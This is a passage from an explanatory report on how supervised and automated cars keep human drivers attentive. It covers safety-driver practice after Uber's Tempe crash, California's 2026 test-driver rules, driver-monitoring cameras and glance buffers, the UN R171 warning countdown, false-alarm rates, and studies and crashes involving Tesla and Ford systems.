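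The NTSB thought that the second person in Uber's test cars had done more than take notes. A second person can spot a hazard that the driver has missed, and their presence can remind the driver to do the job. Vasquez would probably not have looked down for 26 seconds with a colleague in the next seat. Removing the second person also gave the driver a reason to look away from the road, because the driver then had to touch the tablet to record an event.

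A second person may help less than expected, however, because both people see the same faultless record and may come to trust the software together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the driver and the colleague each miss one hazard in ten. If their lapses are unrelated, they both miss only one hazard in 100. If the colleague misses half of the hazards that the driver misses, they both miss one in 20. The colleague also has to speak before the driver can respond, which uses up time in an emergency that leaves only two seconds.

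A second person in the car is probably most useful for preventing long, deliberate distraction and least useful when something goes wrong suddenly. After the crash, Uber went back to having two people in each car and made the one in the passenger seat a backup observer as well as a note-taker.

Pennsylvania, where Uber resumed testing, published guidance in July 2018 that the crash had strongly influenced. Under the guidance, tests above 25 mph should have either a second person in the front or a lone driver with extra training. By the time of the NTSB's report, every company testing there had two people in its cars. Treating the two options as substitutes is questionable, because extra training would have done little about a driver who chose to look at a phone.

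### Cameras and footage

Uber already had a camera pointed at Vasquez, but managers told the NTSB that they rarely spot-checked the footage, and usually did so after someone had reported a possible violation. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash.

Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 drivers who had broken its phone policy. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, although its rules made using a phone at the wheel grounds for dismissal. Uber made few checks, so the true number of offenders was probably higher.

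Frequent checks can be quick. Vasquez was looking towards the bottom of the console for about a third of the time the car was moving on her last trip. Five still images picked at random from that time would have had roughly an 87% chance of including at least one that showed her looking there. A reviewer might have excused one such image, since drivers do glance down, but a few dozen random images would have revealed the pattern. Checks of her earlier trips would have shown the same pattern only if she behaved similarly on them, which nobody has established.

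Reviewing footage afterwards can correct a driver's habits, but it happens too late to stop a glance away from the road that leads to a crash. Uber therefore added a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver has looked away for several seconds. The system also sends a report to a supervisor, who watches the clip. Uber told the NTSB that it used the system for coaching.

In the Tempe crash, Vasquez looked down six seconds before impact. To stop in time, she would have had to be braking hard by about two seconds before impact. A chime three seconds after she looked down would have left her about one second to look up, understand what she saw and press the brake. A chime after four seconds would have been too late for her to stop, although braking could still have made the impact less severe.

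The reports would probably have mattered more than the last chime. The 26.5-second glance came about 23 minutes before the crash, and seven of the glances in the final three minutes lasted at least three seconds. A supervisor who received those reports immediately could have told her to pull over. This requires a supervisor on duty who reads the reports and has the authority to stop the car, and a system that doesn't send so many trivial reports that supervisors ignore them.

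A camera also cannot detect whether a driver who faces the road is ready to act. The Volvo drivers who watched the obstacle but still hit it would probably have set off few chimes in the last seconds before impact.

### Testing how drivers respond

Staged emergencies can measure readiness more directly. Uber's trainees had to pass a driving test, and the consortium recommends periodic re-evaluation. But trainees know when they are being tested, so their results may not show how they would respond on a routine shift months later, when they may not be trying as hard.

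A driver's responses to the car's alerts are not a much better guide to attentiveness. About 19 minutes before the crash, Uber's software alerted Vasquez that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. She recorded the event on the tablet, as Uber had trained her to do, and soon re-engaged the software. A supervisor judging her on that takeover would have found little fault. But to avoid the crash, she had to notice a hazard without an alert, which is a different ability.

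A more realistic test would surprise drivers on a closed track, as the Volvo experiment did. A company could repeat it every few months, although drivers would soon learn to expect the inflatable car. Staging such a failure on a public road would be even more realistic, but it would endanger other people.

Uber also told drivers to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. This saves a fraction of a second once the driver decides to act. It may also make holding a phone harder, if someone checks that drivers follow the instruction.

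### California's 2026 rules

Arizona had almost no requirements for testing with a person on board. California has long required a permit, and the new rules in its DMV's *Order to Adopt* set out what companies must require of their test drivers.

Section 227.32 requires a test driver either to have "situational awareness" of the system and the vehicle in relation to their surroundings, or to be actively monitoring the vehicle and able to take physical control immediately. The definition of a test driver elsewhere in the rules requires both supervision and readiness, so it rules out a driver who is aware of the traffic but not ready to take over, whom the "or" in Section 227.32 alone might excuse. The California DMV explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that it reworded the definition to clarify the expected tasks, which include watching how the car steers and brakes as well as what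 is happening around it.

The driver must also know the system's limitations and obey traffic law even while the software is driving, except where safety requires otherwise.

Section 227.34 requires applicants to have held a valid licence for the previous three years, with no more than one point for certain violations, and not to have been at fault in a crash that injured or killed someone. A conviction for driving under the influence rules them out for ten years. Companies must enrol drivers in a state programme that notifies employers of changes to their records, and immediately remove anyone who stops qualifying.

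Section 227.36 requires an experienced driver to give recruits behind-the-wheel training in what the system can and cannot do. Recruits must also practise recovering from hazardous situations. Companies must match the instruction to each recruit's experience with that type of system and to the system's technical maturity.

The rule does not say how to match test drivers to software. The obvious approach is to give beginners the most polished software and experienced drivers the rough prototypes, which fail more often and in stranger ways. By Bainbridge's argument, drivers supervising polished software need special training too. A company could comply with the rule without providing that training, and the rule sets no minimum number of training hours.

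These three sections limit working hours and require drug and alcohol testing only for drivers of commercial vehicles with a weight rating of 10,001 pounds or more. Those drivers must follow the hours-of-service rules for truck drivers. Uber's Volvos were below that weight, so a driver in the same car in California today would have no set shift limit under these sections. For vehicles of any weight, the sections do not require a camera on the driver, review of footage or a second person.

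The rules on fatigue are stricter for remote drivers than for test drivers in the car. Under section 227.38, a company that uses remote drivers must describe its fatigue risk assessments and how it will reduce the effects of fatigue. Companies have no matching duty for test drivers in the car, who may be just as tired.

A company that applies for a testing permit must also describe its safety case to the department. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The description must cover how the company manages safety risks, so officials could ask what it does about inattentive drivers, though the company chooses the measures. Under these rules, Vasquez would have breached her duty to monitor the car, as she breached Uber's own policy, but Uber would still have had no specific duty to check the footage.

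California is stricter about where the test driver sits. Section 227.24 requires the driver's seat, defined as any position from which a person can perform the driving task. When Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, the employee on board sat in the front passenger seat, where a person can reach the central touchscreen but not the pedals. In California, a company would need a driverless testing permit for that arrangement. To apply for one, it must normally have completed at least 50,000 autonomous miles with a test driver at the wheel.

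An employee in the passenger seat can help with problems that develop slowly, such as a car that has stopped in an awkward place or a passenger who feels ill. That employee could do far less about a pedestrian two seconds ahead than an attentive person with a foot over the brake.

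## How a car decides that its driver is not paying attention

A company can have a supervisor watch its test drivers, but a carmaker has to rely on sensors in the car to monitor its customers. The sensors measure signs of attention, such as a hand on the wheel or the direction of the eyes. Software combines these signs to assess whether the driver is paying attention, and a timer determines when that assessment triggers a warning.

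### What the sensors detect

The older method uses a torque sensor in the steering column to measure how hard the driver twists the wheel. Software treats small, irregular forces as a sign that the driver's hands are on the wheel. On a long straight road, a driver may hold the wheel so lightly that the sensor detects no force, and the car then prompts the driver to hold the wheel even though they already are.

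A capacitive sensor in the rim avoids this problem. Its capacitance changes when a hand touches the wheel, so it can detect a light grip without any twisting, though thick gloves may weaken the signal. Euro NCAP, a European body that rates new cars for safety, gives no points for hand detection to a car that relies on torque alone (*Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol*, 2026). Neither kind of sensor can detect whether the person holding the wheel is reading a text message.

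To monitor the driver's eyes and face, the car needs a camera pointed at them. Small lamps light the face with infrared, which people can't see, so the camera also works at night. Monitoring is harder when something hides the eyes or face. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) requires monitoring to work in anything from bright daylight to near darkness, for all skin tones, for eyelid openings from 6 to 12 mm, and for drivers who wear face masks. It allows monitoring to stop working when the driver has a hat, a long fringe, or sunglasses that let through less than 15% of the camera's infrared light, as long as the car tells the driver within ten seconds. Sunglasses that look black to a person may still be clear in infrared.

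Some cars combine several signals. Tesla's system tracks the driver's eyes, head movement and steering input, according to *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026).

### From a face to a driver state

Software first locates landmarks on the face, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, and uses their arrangement to calculate which way the head is pointing. It can estimate the direction of gaze from the position of the pupil relative to the lamps' reflection on the eye. It then combines these angles with the position of the head to work out whether the driver is looking at the windscreen, a mirror, the touchscreen or their lap.

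Head direction alone is not enough to judge attention, because people often look down without moving their heads. Euro NCAP calls this a "lizard" movement and turning the whole head an "owl" movement. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the international rules for driver assistance that the EU and Japan apply, requires cars to track gaze. It allows them to use head posture when they can't determine gaze, or when head posture reveals inattention sooner.

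The software then times what the eyes are doing. Euro NCAP defines the main driver states as follows, though it lets carmakers use other methods for some of them.

| Driver state | Sign |
|---|---|
| Long distraction | One look away from the road ahead, lasting 3 to 4 seconds |
| Short distraction | Several looks away that add up to 10 seconds within 30 seconds |
| Microsleep | Eyes closed for 1 to 2 seconds |
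| Sleep | Eyes closed for 3 seconds or more |
| Unresponsive | Eyes closed for 6 seconds or more, or no look back at the road within 3 seconds of a distraction warning |

Drowsiness builds up more slowly, so it needs a measure that covers a longer period. A common one is PERCLOS, short for "percentage of eyelid closure", which is the share of time, often over a minute, during which the eyelids cover at least 80% of the pupils. If a driver's eyes are that far shut for a total of nine seconds in a minute, PERCLOS is 15%. Slow blinks and drooping lids raise it much more than normal blinks, which are very short.

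PERCLOS is an average over a minute, so it responds slowly to a sudden lapse. If an otherwise alert driver nods off for three seconds, it rises by only five percentage points, but at 120 km/h the car travels 100 metres in that time. Systems therefore also need a rule for single long closures. Looking down lowers the eyelids too, so the software can classify a driver who is reading a phone as drowsy.

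### How a glance buffer works

A timer that restarts with every look at the road will miss a driver who keeps going back to a phone. A glance buffer addresses this by keeping a running balance of time spent looking at the road and away from it. One published example is AttenD, which Katja Kircher and Christer Ahlström developed in Sweden.

The AttenD buffer holds at most two seconds, and it is full when the driver has been watching the road. When the driver looks elsewhere, the buffer drains by one second every second, and if it reaches zero, the software classifies the driver as distracted. When the driver looks back, the buffer stays level for a tenth of a second, to give the eyes and mind time to readjust, and then refills at the same rate. Drivers need to check their mirrors and speedometer, so the buffer starts to drain only after they have looked at those for one second.

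Here is an invented example of a driver reading a message in three short glances.

| Driver looks at | For | Buffer afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Road | Several seconds | 2.0 s |
| Phone | 1.2 s | 0.8 s |
| Road | 0.5 s | 1.2 s |
| Phone | 1.0 s | 0.2 s |
| Road | 0.4 s | 0.5 s |
| Phone | 0.5 s | 0.0 s |

AttenD classifies this driver as distracted 3.6 seconds after the first look at the phone, although no glance lasted more than 1.2 seconds. The glances add up to 2.7 seconds, whereas Euro NCAP's definition of short distraction requires ten.

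Some evidence supports a limit of about two seconds. *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* (Mütze, 2024) cites a 2006 study of everyday driving in which looking away for more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. But a fixed limit doesn't account for traffic, so two seconds may be too long beside a school and shorter than necessary on an empty motorway.

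### Eyes on the road and mind elsewhere

A full buffer shows only that the driver has been looking in the right direction. UNECE acknowledges that monitoring systems are "currently not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement". In the Volvo experiment, some drivers watched the road for five seconds and still hit the obstacle. AttenD would have classified them as attentive, because it refills an empty buffer in 2.1 seconds.

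Mental distraction can make a driver look more attentive. Drivers who are having a demanding conversation or thinking about a problem tend to stare at the centre of the road and check their surroundings less, so they spend a larger share of the time with their eyes on the road. Software could treat an unusually still gaze as a warning sign, but a driver on a straight, empty road may also have one.

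A more direct test would check whether the driver looks at a hazard when one appears. The car would have to match the cabin camera's data with what its outward cameras detect, and it could test the driver only when there was a hazard to look at. Even this would not have identified all the Volvo drivers who crashed, since some saw the obstacle and expected the car to deal with it.

### The countdown in Regulation 171

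Once the software classifies a driver as inattentive, the car has to respond. Regulation 171 sets the latest time for each step of that response when the driver looks away while the car is travelling faster than 10 km/h. The distances in the table assume a steady 120 km/h.

| Time since driver looked away | What the car must do | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | Show a prompt to look at the road, normally with a sound or vibration | 167 m |
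| 8 s | Repeat the request more strongly, always with a sound or vibration | 267 m |
| 13 s | Tell the driver to take over the steering, or both steering and speed, immediately | 433 m |
| 18 s | Start bringing itself to a safe stop | 600 m |

The car runs a separate countdown for the driver's hands. It must show a prompt within five seconds of the driver letting go of the wheel, or within ten if it can confirm that the driver's eyes are on the road. It must add a sound or vibration within another ten seconds, and begin stopping within ten more. A driver who watches the road but never touches the wheel may therefore have up to 30 seconds before the car begins stopping.

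These are maximum times, and UNECE lets carmakers warn earlier, skip steps or give several warnings at once. The car must not start a lane change while it is warning an inattentive driver. A car that can propose or start lane changes itself must also be able to move towards a slower lane or the emergency lane during an emergency stop on a motorway, where this is safe.

The driver can end the eyes-on countdown by looking back at the road, or at another area relevant to driving, for as long as the situation requires and for at least 0.2 seconds. Once the car tells the driver to take over, looking back is no longer enough, and the driver must take control of the steering, or of both steering and speed, as the car has asked. Carmakers must also have a way to deal with repeated short glances, for example by requiring a longer look at the road, but the regulation does not prescribe an algorithm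 such as AttenD.

Looking at the dashboard does not count as attention to the road. The European Transport Safety Council, the campaign group where Mütze works, proposed this rule because touchscreens mix driving information with apps and music controls. AttenD, by contrast, allows drivers a second to check the speedometer before the buffer starts to drain.

The last step is a lockout. After inattention has triggered a second emergency stop, if not sooner, the car must prevent the driver from using the feature again until the car is restarted. This threshold is high, because a driver could ignore every warning until the car began to stop, then respond and switch the software back on.

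The countdown is still much stricter than the one it replaces. Mütze explains that the older rules checked only for hands on the wheel and allowed 15 seconds before a visual warning, 30 before a sound and a minute before the system switched off. A car at 120 km/h travels two kilometres in that minute.

Mütze nevertheless argues that five seconds is too long to wait before first prompting the driver to look at the road. EU rules for distraction warnings in ordinary driving normally allow 3.5 seconds above 50 km/h, although they allow six at lower speeds, which Mütze also criticises. Mütze prefers two seconds for driver assistance, or 3.5 at most.

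The main argument for a longer limit is that the software keeps the car in its lane while the driver looks away, and that drivers get fewer warnings about harmless glances. But the driver is there to step in when the software makes a mistake. The Volvo drivers had about three seconds to react to the obstacle, so a driver who looked away just before it appeared could have hit it before a five-second timer ran out. A two-second timer would have left that driver about a second to look up and respond, which is probably too little for many people. Shorter limits may help more by discouraging long glances than by warning drivers in the middle of one.

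All these times come from the original 2024 text. Amendments that became binding in September 2025 (United Nations, 2025) allow some systems to skip requests for hands on the wheel, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024). A car that skips these requests has to rely mainly on its camera to judge whether the driver is paying attention. The UN adopted further amendments in June 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) describes as strengthening driver monitoring and warnings. Cars approved under the later versions may therefore follow different countdowns.

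### What Tesla and Ford tell their drivers

Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on highways, so it uses a camera to check that they are watching the road. According to Ford's *Why am I getting a watch the road warning with BlueCruise*, a driver who looks away gets visual prompts and a chime, and if these don't work, the car slows to a stop. Ford's *Why am I seeing frequent “Watch the road” warnings* instead says that the car slows to about 5 mph. Ford may have changed the system between versions. A car moving at 5 mph on a highway is still a hazard, but it does far less damage if it hits something than a car at full speed.

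Tesla tells owners in its manual that they must respond to escalating warnings. The Netherlands edition describes the warnings in the same words, although Dutch regulators approved FSD Supervised under Regulation 171 and the US has no equivalent approval.

Tesla suspends the feature for a week after five strikeouts. In 2024 the company added together the strikeouts of everyone who drove the car, according to release notes in Not Tesla App's *FSD (Supervised) v12.4.2*, so one careless driver in a family could make the others lose it too.

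A good system needs both a slowdown like Ford's and a suspension like Tesla's, because they address different problems. Slowing the car protects a driver who can't respond to a warning because they have fallen asleep or become ill. The threat of a suspension may influence a driver who often looks at a phone, but it can't help one who is already unconscious.

Carmakers also have to decide what to do about a driver who is drowsy but awake. Popa reports that Raja Krishnamoorthi, a US congressman, has objected to a Tesla message that encourages such drivers to "stay focused with FSD". Letting the software steer may keep a drowsy driver from drifting out of the lane, but it also leaves the driver with less to do, which could make it harder to stay awake.

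Euro NCAP accepts switching on assisted driving as a response once a driver has fallen asleep or had a microsleep. That is easier to defend, because someone who is asleep can't steer. For drowsiness, Euro NCAP lets the car suggest places to rest, which is better advice for someone who can still pull over.

Some drivers deliberately defeat the monitoring in their cars.

### How outside testers rate the safeguards

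The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research group, rates these safeguards as good, acceptable, marginal or poor. To earn a good rating, a system must ensure that drivers keep their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel or ready to grab it, as Automotive Fleet reported when IIHS announced the programme. It also needs escalating alerts and a suitable emergency procedure for drivers who don't respond. IIHS's *Partial Driving Automation Safeguards* (2024) adds a test of cooperative steering, which means that the driver can steer without the assistance switching off.

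In March 2024 IIHS rated the safeguards of 14 partial driving automation systems from nine brands, including Ford and Tesla. It rated the Teammate system in the Lexus LS acceptable, two systems marginal, 11 poor and none good (*First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, 2024). Carmakers can change their monitoring with a software update, so these ratings are an unreliable guide to the same brands' cars in late 2026. The ratings also cover only safeguards, so a system that steers very well could still be rated poor.

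Euro NCAP scores each car out of 100 separately for how well it assists the driver and how well it keeps the driver engaged, then counts only the lower score. A car that scores 90 for assistance and 60 for engagement gets 60, and better steering would not raise its grade. This is consistent with the concern that people watch less when the software is more capable. Another score covers what happens when a sensor fails, the driver stops responding or a collision is imminent.

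Euro NCAP gives driver monitoring 25 of its 100 engagement points, with five for detecting hands and up to 20 for detecting and responding to distraction, including phone use. A system can earn four bonus points, counted toward that 20-point limit, for a lockout that lasts the rest of the journey after three distractions within at most 30 minutes. This lockout comes much sooner than the one in Regulation 171, which may not start until a second emergency stop.

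Euro NCAP is more lenient in one respect when the software is steering. A carmaker may extend a three-second limit on looking away to as much as 4.5 seconds if the car keeps the limit at three seconds in at least one kind of demanding situation, such as complex traffic. The longer limit makes sense if the software is more dependable on a quiet motorway, but it also gives drivers more time to look away on long, uneventful stretches, where their attention is most likely to drift.

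These assisted-driving grades are separate from Euro NCAP's star ratings. To give carmakers a reason to care about the grades, Euro NCAP gives a car with assisted driving driver-monitoring points towards its stars only if the car earns at least half the points in the driver-monitoring test and at least half in a test of how well it shares the steering with the driver.

### Why many warnings are wrong

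Even an accurate monitoring system can give mostly false warnings if its drivers are usually attentive. As an invented example, suppose a car divides a long drive into 1,000 equal time windows and judges the driver in each one. It detects 90% of the windows in which the driver is inattentive and wrongly gives a warning in 1% of the others.

| | Driver inattentive 2% of the time | Driver inattentive 0.2% of the time |
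|---|---|---|
| Inattentive windows | 20 | 2 |
| Correct warnings | 18 | 1.8 |
| Attentive windows | 980 | 998 |
| False warnings | 9.8 | 10 |
| Share of warnings that are false | 35% | 85% |

The monitoring system is equally accurate in both columns. The second driver has far fewer lapses, but the number of false warnings hardly changes, so a larger share of the warnings are false. To bring that share down to about 35%, the carmaker would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1%.

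If each window lasts ten seconds, the drive takes about two hours and 47 minutes, and either driver gets a false warning roughly every 17 minutes. The second driver, who is more attentive, gets fewer than two correct warnings on the whole drive. That driver could reasonably conclude that most warnings are false, and may then be slow to respond to a correct one.

In practice, false alarms are unlikely to be spread evenly across drivers. Ford tells owners that they may get "watch the road" warnings while watching the road if sunglasses, a mask or headgear hides their face. One driver might get a false warning every few minutes because of a particular pair of glasses, while another gets none. An average false-alarm rate can hide this difference, so a carmaker also needs to know how many drivers get frequent false warnings.

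Drivers and engineers may also disagree about which warnings are false. If a driver looks at the touchscreen for six seconds to find a motorway exit, the camera has measured the glance correctly and the warning follows the rules. The driver may still consider the warning a mistake, and is likely to trust the next one less.

A carmaker can reduce false alarms by waiting longer before the car warns the driver, but real lapses then last longer too. Escalating the warnings in steps partly solves this problem. A brief tracking error may cause an unnecessary prompt after five seconds, but it will probably clear up before the car begins to stop at 18 seconds. It makes sense to require more evidence for the later steps, because a mistaken stop on a motorway could cause a crash, while a mistaken prompt is only a nuisance. Escalation works less well when the cause of the error persists, as it does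 with sunglasses. The driver then needs another way to show that they are paying attention, such as touching the wheel.

Carmakers can also make lapses in attention less dangerous without warning the driver each time. Euro NCAP gives points for a car that triggers its collision warning or emergency braking at least 0.2 seconds earlier when the driver is looking away. Such a car may stop giving distraction warnings for the rest of the journey once the driver has acknowledged the first. This reduces false alarms, but a driver who is distracted later may get no reminder to look up.

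A carmaker can also lose points if its system annoys drivers. Euro NCAP's testers drive each car on the road, and under the *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) they may withhold the driver-monitoring score if drivers would find the system seriously hard to accept.

False warnings become a bigger problem if the warnings work. If warnings cut a driver's inattention from 2% of the time to 0.2%, the share of warnings that are false rises from 35% to 85%, even though the monitoring is as accurate as before.

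## Whether attention warnings keep drivers watching

A warning is useful only if the driver then watches the road, but a car can usually detect only that the driver has touched the wheel or looked up. Researchers have good evidence that warnings get drivers to do these things, but much weaker evidence that warnings get them to pay attention.

### The case for warnings

A driver who is looking elsewhere can easily miss a silent message on a screen, so many carmakers add sounds, and sometimes vibration, when the driver doesn't respond. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Politis, Brewster and Pollick showing that drivers are more likely to respond when a warning reaches several senses at once.

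Mueller and colleagues at IIHS and MIT followed 14 people through their first month with a 2020 Tesla Model 3. None had used supervised driving software before. At that time, Autopilot judged attention only by the force on the steering wheel. The first warning was a flashing light and a written message on the central screen, without sound. If the driver did not respond, the car added tones, then slowed and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

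The drivers covered 12,161 miles on Autopilot and received 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. They ended 98% of these at the silent first stage, after three seconds on average. They had both hands off the wheel for 48% of the ten seconds before a first-stage warning and 35% of the ten seconds after it.

The warnings did less to keep drivers' eyes on the road. Drivers looked at the road or mirrors 77% of the time before a first-stage warning, but only 56% while it was showing, because many turned to the screen. Afterwards the figure rose to 74%. Drawing drivers' eyes off the road is a drawback in a safety message, but Tesla had designed this warning to get hands on the wheel, so it is a poor test of warnings that tell drivers to look up.

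The change over the month is better evidence that warnings work. Warnings that escalated beyond the first stage fell from 4.2 to 1.5 per 1,000 Autopilot miles, a drop of 64%. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to four, two and one in the next three, but these figures need some caution because one driver accounted for 12 of the 16. Mueller called escalating warnings "very effective in getting drivers to change their behavior" in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024).

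In the Volvo track experiment, Victor and colleagues concluded that warnings kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but more than a quarter of the drivers who had them still hit the obstacle.

### How drivers adapted over a month

In the Tesla study, escalated warnings became rarer, but first-stage warnings rose 26% between the first week and the fourth, from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles.

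Cameras in the cars recorded what the drivers did around the time of these warnings. By the fourth week, the share of time they spent with both hands off the wheel had risen by 33 percentage points. The share they spent on activities unrelated to driving, such as handling a phone, had risen by nine points, and so had the share they spent looking somewhere other than the road or the screen. They also let go of the wheel about a second sooner after a warning ended.

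Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers learned how long they could do other things before the car's response became unpleasant. They cite Atwood, Guo and Blanco, who observed that people develop an internal timer for these warnings after fairly brief exposure.

IIHS and MIT found a similar drift when they lent 29 volunteers a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks each. The volunteers ate, groomed themselves and used electronics more often when the software was steering than when it was off. Volvo updated the software twice during the study. The drivers who had the car before Volvo improved its attention warnings became more distracted in the second half of their month.

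Those who drove after that update were distracted for more than 30% of the time from start to finish, though they did not become more distracted. The new warnings may have kept distraction from rising, but the researchers had also begun to recruit only people who drove a lot on highways. Ian Reagan, who led the study, said the team could not be sure that the software changes explained the differences between groups.

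IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* describes an earlier Volvo study in which drivers were more than twice as likely to appear disengaged after a month with the software as they were at the start.

None of these studies had a comparison group that used the same software without warnings, so they can't show whether warnings make drivers less attentive. Drivers' trust in the software probably also grew over the month. Perhaps their attention would have drifted even without warnings, and for longer at a time.

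Replacing long lapses in attention with short ones could make driving safer. Suppose a hazard leaves a driver five seconds to act, and the driver needs two seconds after looking up. A driver who looks away for 15 seconds is in danger if the hazard appears during the first 12. If the same driver instead looks away five times for three seconds each, the driver always has enough time. That holds only if the driver takes in the road between lapses, and a very brief glance at it may not be enough.

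### What a low number of warnings means

Companies and researchers can turn warnings into several measures of attention:

- Warnings per hour: the number of warnings divided by the hours driven with the software on.
- Response time: the time from the start of a warning until the driver does what it asks.
- Lockouts per 1,000 miles: the number of lockouts divided by the miles driven with the software on, times 1,000.

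The Tesla drivers in the IIHS study received about 317 warnings and 1.3 lockouts per 1,000 Autopilot miles. At a steady 60 mph, that would be about 19 warnings an hour.

These numbers depend on the car as well as the driver. In the invented example below, three drivers each get one warning in an hour.

| Driver | Car warns after | Looks away from the road in an hour | Warnings | Total time looking away |
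|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 3 s | 60 of 1 s and one of 4 s | 1 | 64 s |
| Inattentive, in a lenient car | 10 s | 40 of 7 s and one of 11 s | 1 | 291 s |
| Inattentive, has learned the timer | 5 s | 100 of 4 s and one of 6 s | 1 | 406 s |

The third driver looks away for more than six times as long as the first but gets the same score. If the second driver's carmaker cut its limit from ten seconds to five, that driver would get 41 warnings an hour instead of one for the same behavior. Warning counts can therefore be compared over time only if the carmaker has kept the same limits and sensors, which is rare in cars that get frequent software updates.

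The measures can also contradict each other. In the IIHS results, escalated warnings fell by 64% and lockouts almost disappeared, but first-stage warnings rose by 26%. A carmaker could report only the first two results, and a critic only the third. The video supports the critic on attention, although the longest lapses did become rarer.

Researchers can also calculate response time only for drivers who respond. Mueller and colleagues excluded warnings that ended before the driver put a hand on the wheel, and warnings where a hand was already on it. For the remaining warnings, response times hardly changed over the month, at about 2.8 seconds in both the first week and the fourth. The drivers spent much less time holding the wheel as the month went on, but response times did not reflect this.

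A high warning count can also mislead. In 52% of the first-stage warnings for which the video showed the driver's hands, at least one hand was already on the wheel when the warning began, but the sensor missed it because the driver wasn't turning the wheel enough. Those drivers may or may not have been watching the road.

Better measures would be the share of time drivers look away from the road and the length of their longest glances away, in a random sample of trips. Researchers could compare both between carmakers with different warning rules. These measures would still not identify drivers who look at the road while thinking about something else.

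### The 2023 Autopilot recall

Tesla's 2023 recall shows how hard it is to judge a change in warnings. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, had been investigating crashes involving Autopilot. It concluded that Autopilot took over much of the driving but did too little to keep drivers engaged.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars, nearly all of its vehicles on US roads, to make drivers pay more attention while using Autopilot. Tesla made the change remotely, through a software update that added more warnings. The 2 million figure is from *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* (Shepardson, 2026).

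NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 and immediately opened a recall query into whether the update had worked, according to testimony submitted to the Oregon Legislature. CarExpert's *Study shows how new car safety tech is driving people to distraction* reports that the regulator found some of the changes to be optional and reversible. This is a serious weakness in a remedy for misuse, because a driver who wants to watch a film is less likely than a careful driver to turn on extra warnings and more likely to turn them off.

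Warning counts alone could not show whether the recall worked. An update that adds warnings will normally raise the count at first, even if drivers become more attentive. If the count later fell, drivers could have become more attentive or learned what triggers the new warnings. Crashes are closer to what the regulator cares about, but they are rare, and comparing crash rates before and after the update would require knowing the miles driven on Autopilot in each period. Filming the same drivers before and after the update would be the most direct test.

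The IIHS study cannot serve as that test because its cars ran software from 2021 and 2022, before the recall, when Autopilot did not yet use the cabin camera to monitor drivers.

### Two Ford drivers who had just received warnings

In early 2024, two drivers using Ford's hands-free BlueCruise hit stationary cars on US motorways eight days apart, killing three people. Both had received a warning to look at the road less than 30 seconds before crashing. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reconstructs the two crashes.

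On the night of February 24, a Ford Mustang Mach-E travelling at about 75 mph in San Antonio, Texas, hit a Honda stopped in the middle lane. The Honda's driver, who had been drinking heavily, died. The Ford's driver had been following directions on the central screen to a charging station. His car warned him to look at the road 29 seconds before the crash and again eight seconds before it. The car's camera recorded where he looked in the last five seconds.

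| Driver looks at | For |
|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Central screen | 1.6 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Central screen | 1.0 s |
| Road | 0.2 s |

Ford's software issued a warning after a driver looked away for five seconds, but a 0.2-second glance at the road usually restarted the timer. It therefore classified this driver as attentive for the whole five seconds. The NTSB estimates that he spent 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds looking away.

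AttenD's glance buffer would have detected the driver's inattention before the crash. Even if the buffer had been full five seconds before impact, it would have run out with 2.3 seconds left, during his second look at the screen. That would have been very late, since at 75 mph the car was only about 77 metres from impact. But if he had been watching the road before each of his earlier long looks, AttenD would also have reacted to them about three seconds sooner than Ford's timer.

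At 3:16 a.m. on March 3, another Mach-E hit a stopped Hyundai in roadworks in Philadelphia and pushed it into the car in front. The drivers of both stopped cars died. The Mach-E was travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone. Its driver was impaired by alcohol, and the NTSB concluded that she was probably using a phone. Newsday reports that prosecutors later charged her with homicide while driving under the influence.

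One driver's car warned her to look at the road 26 seconds before a crash. For the last five seconds before impact, the system recorded her as looking through the windscreen. Investigators tested the same model with another person and found that the camera could not distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone in the same line of sight.

The warnings in both cars had worked by the usual measures. Both drivers looked up, as far as the cameras could detect, and neither warning led to a lockout. The drivers' response times would have raised no concern in a review.

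The software did not brake in either crash. Ford had designed its adaptive cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles above 65 mph, because the sensors can confuse signs and bridges with stopped cars, and braking for them would endanger the traffic behind. Emergency braking could still act at those speeds, but only if the system detected an obstacle with high confidence. BlueCruise allowed hands-free driving at up to 80 mph. The owner's manual did not specifically state that the cruise control would ignore stationary vehicles above 65 mph, so even a careful reader could have overestimated what the system could do.

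The NTSB recommended that Ford's new cars warn drivers about repeated short glances away from the road, distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone in front of it, and issue warnings that engage more than one sense from the start. It asked NHTSA to require similar monitoring in all new cars with Level 2 software.

The NTSB also questioned whether supervised driving software makes driving safer. It wrote that research shows collision warnings and automatic emergency braking prevent crashes, but that any extra benefit from automated steering is uncertain and has to outweigh the risk of distraction. It cited an IIHS comparison of Nissan and BMW models in which cars with Level 2 software did not crash less often than similar cars with only crash-avoidance features. Those cars dated from 2013 to 2019, so the comparison is weak evidence about software from late 2026.

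### Videos of sleeping drivers

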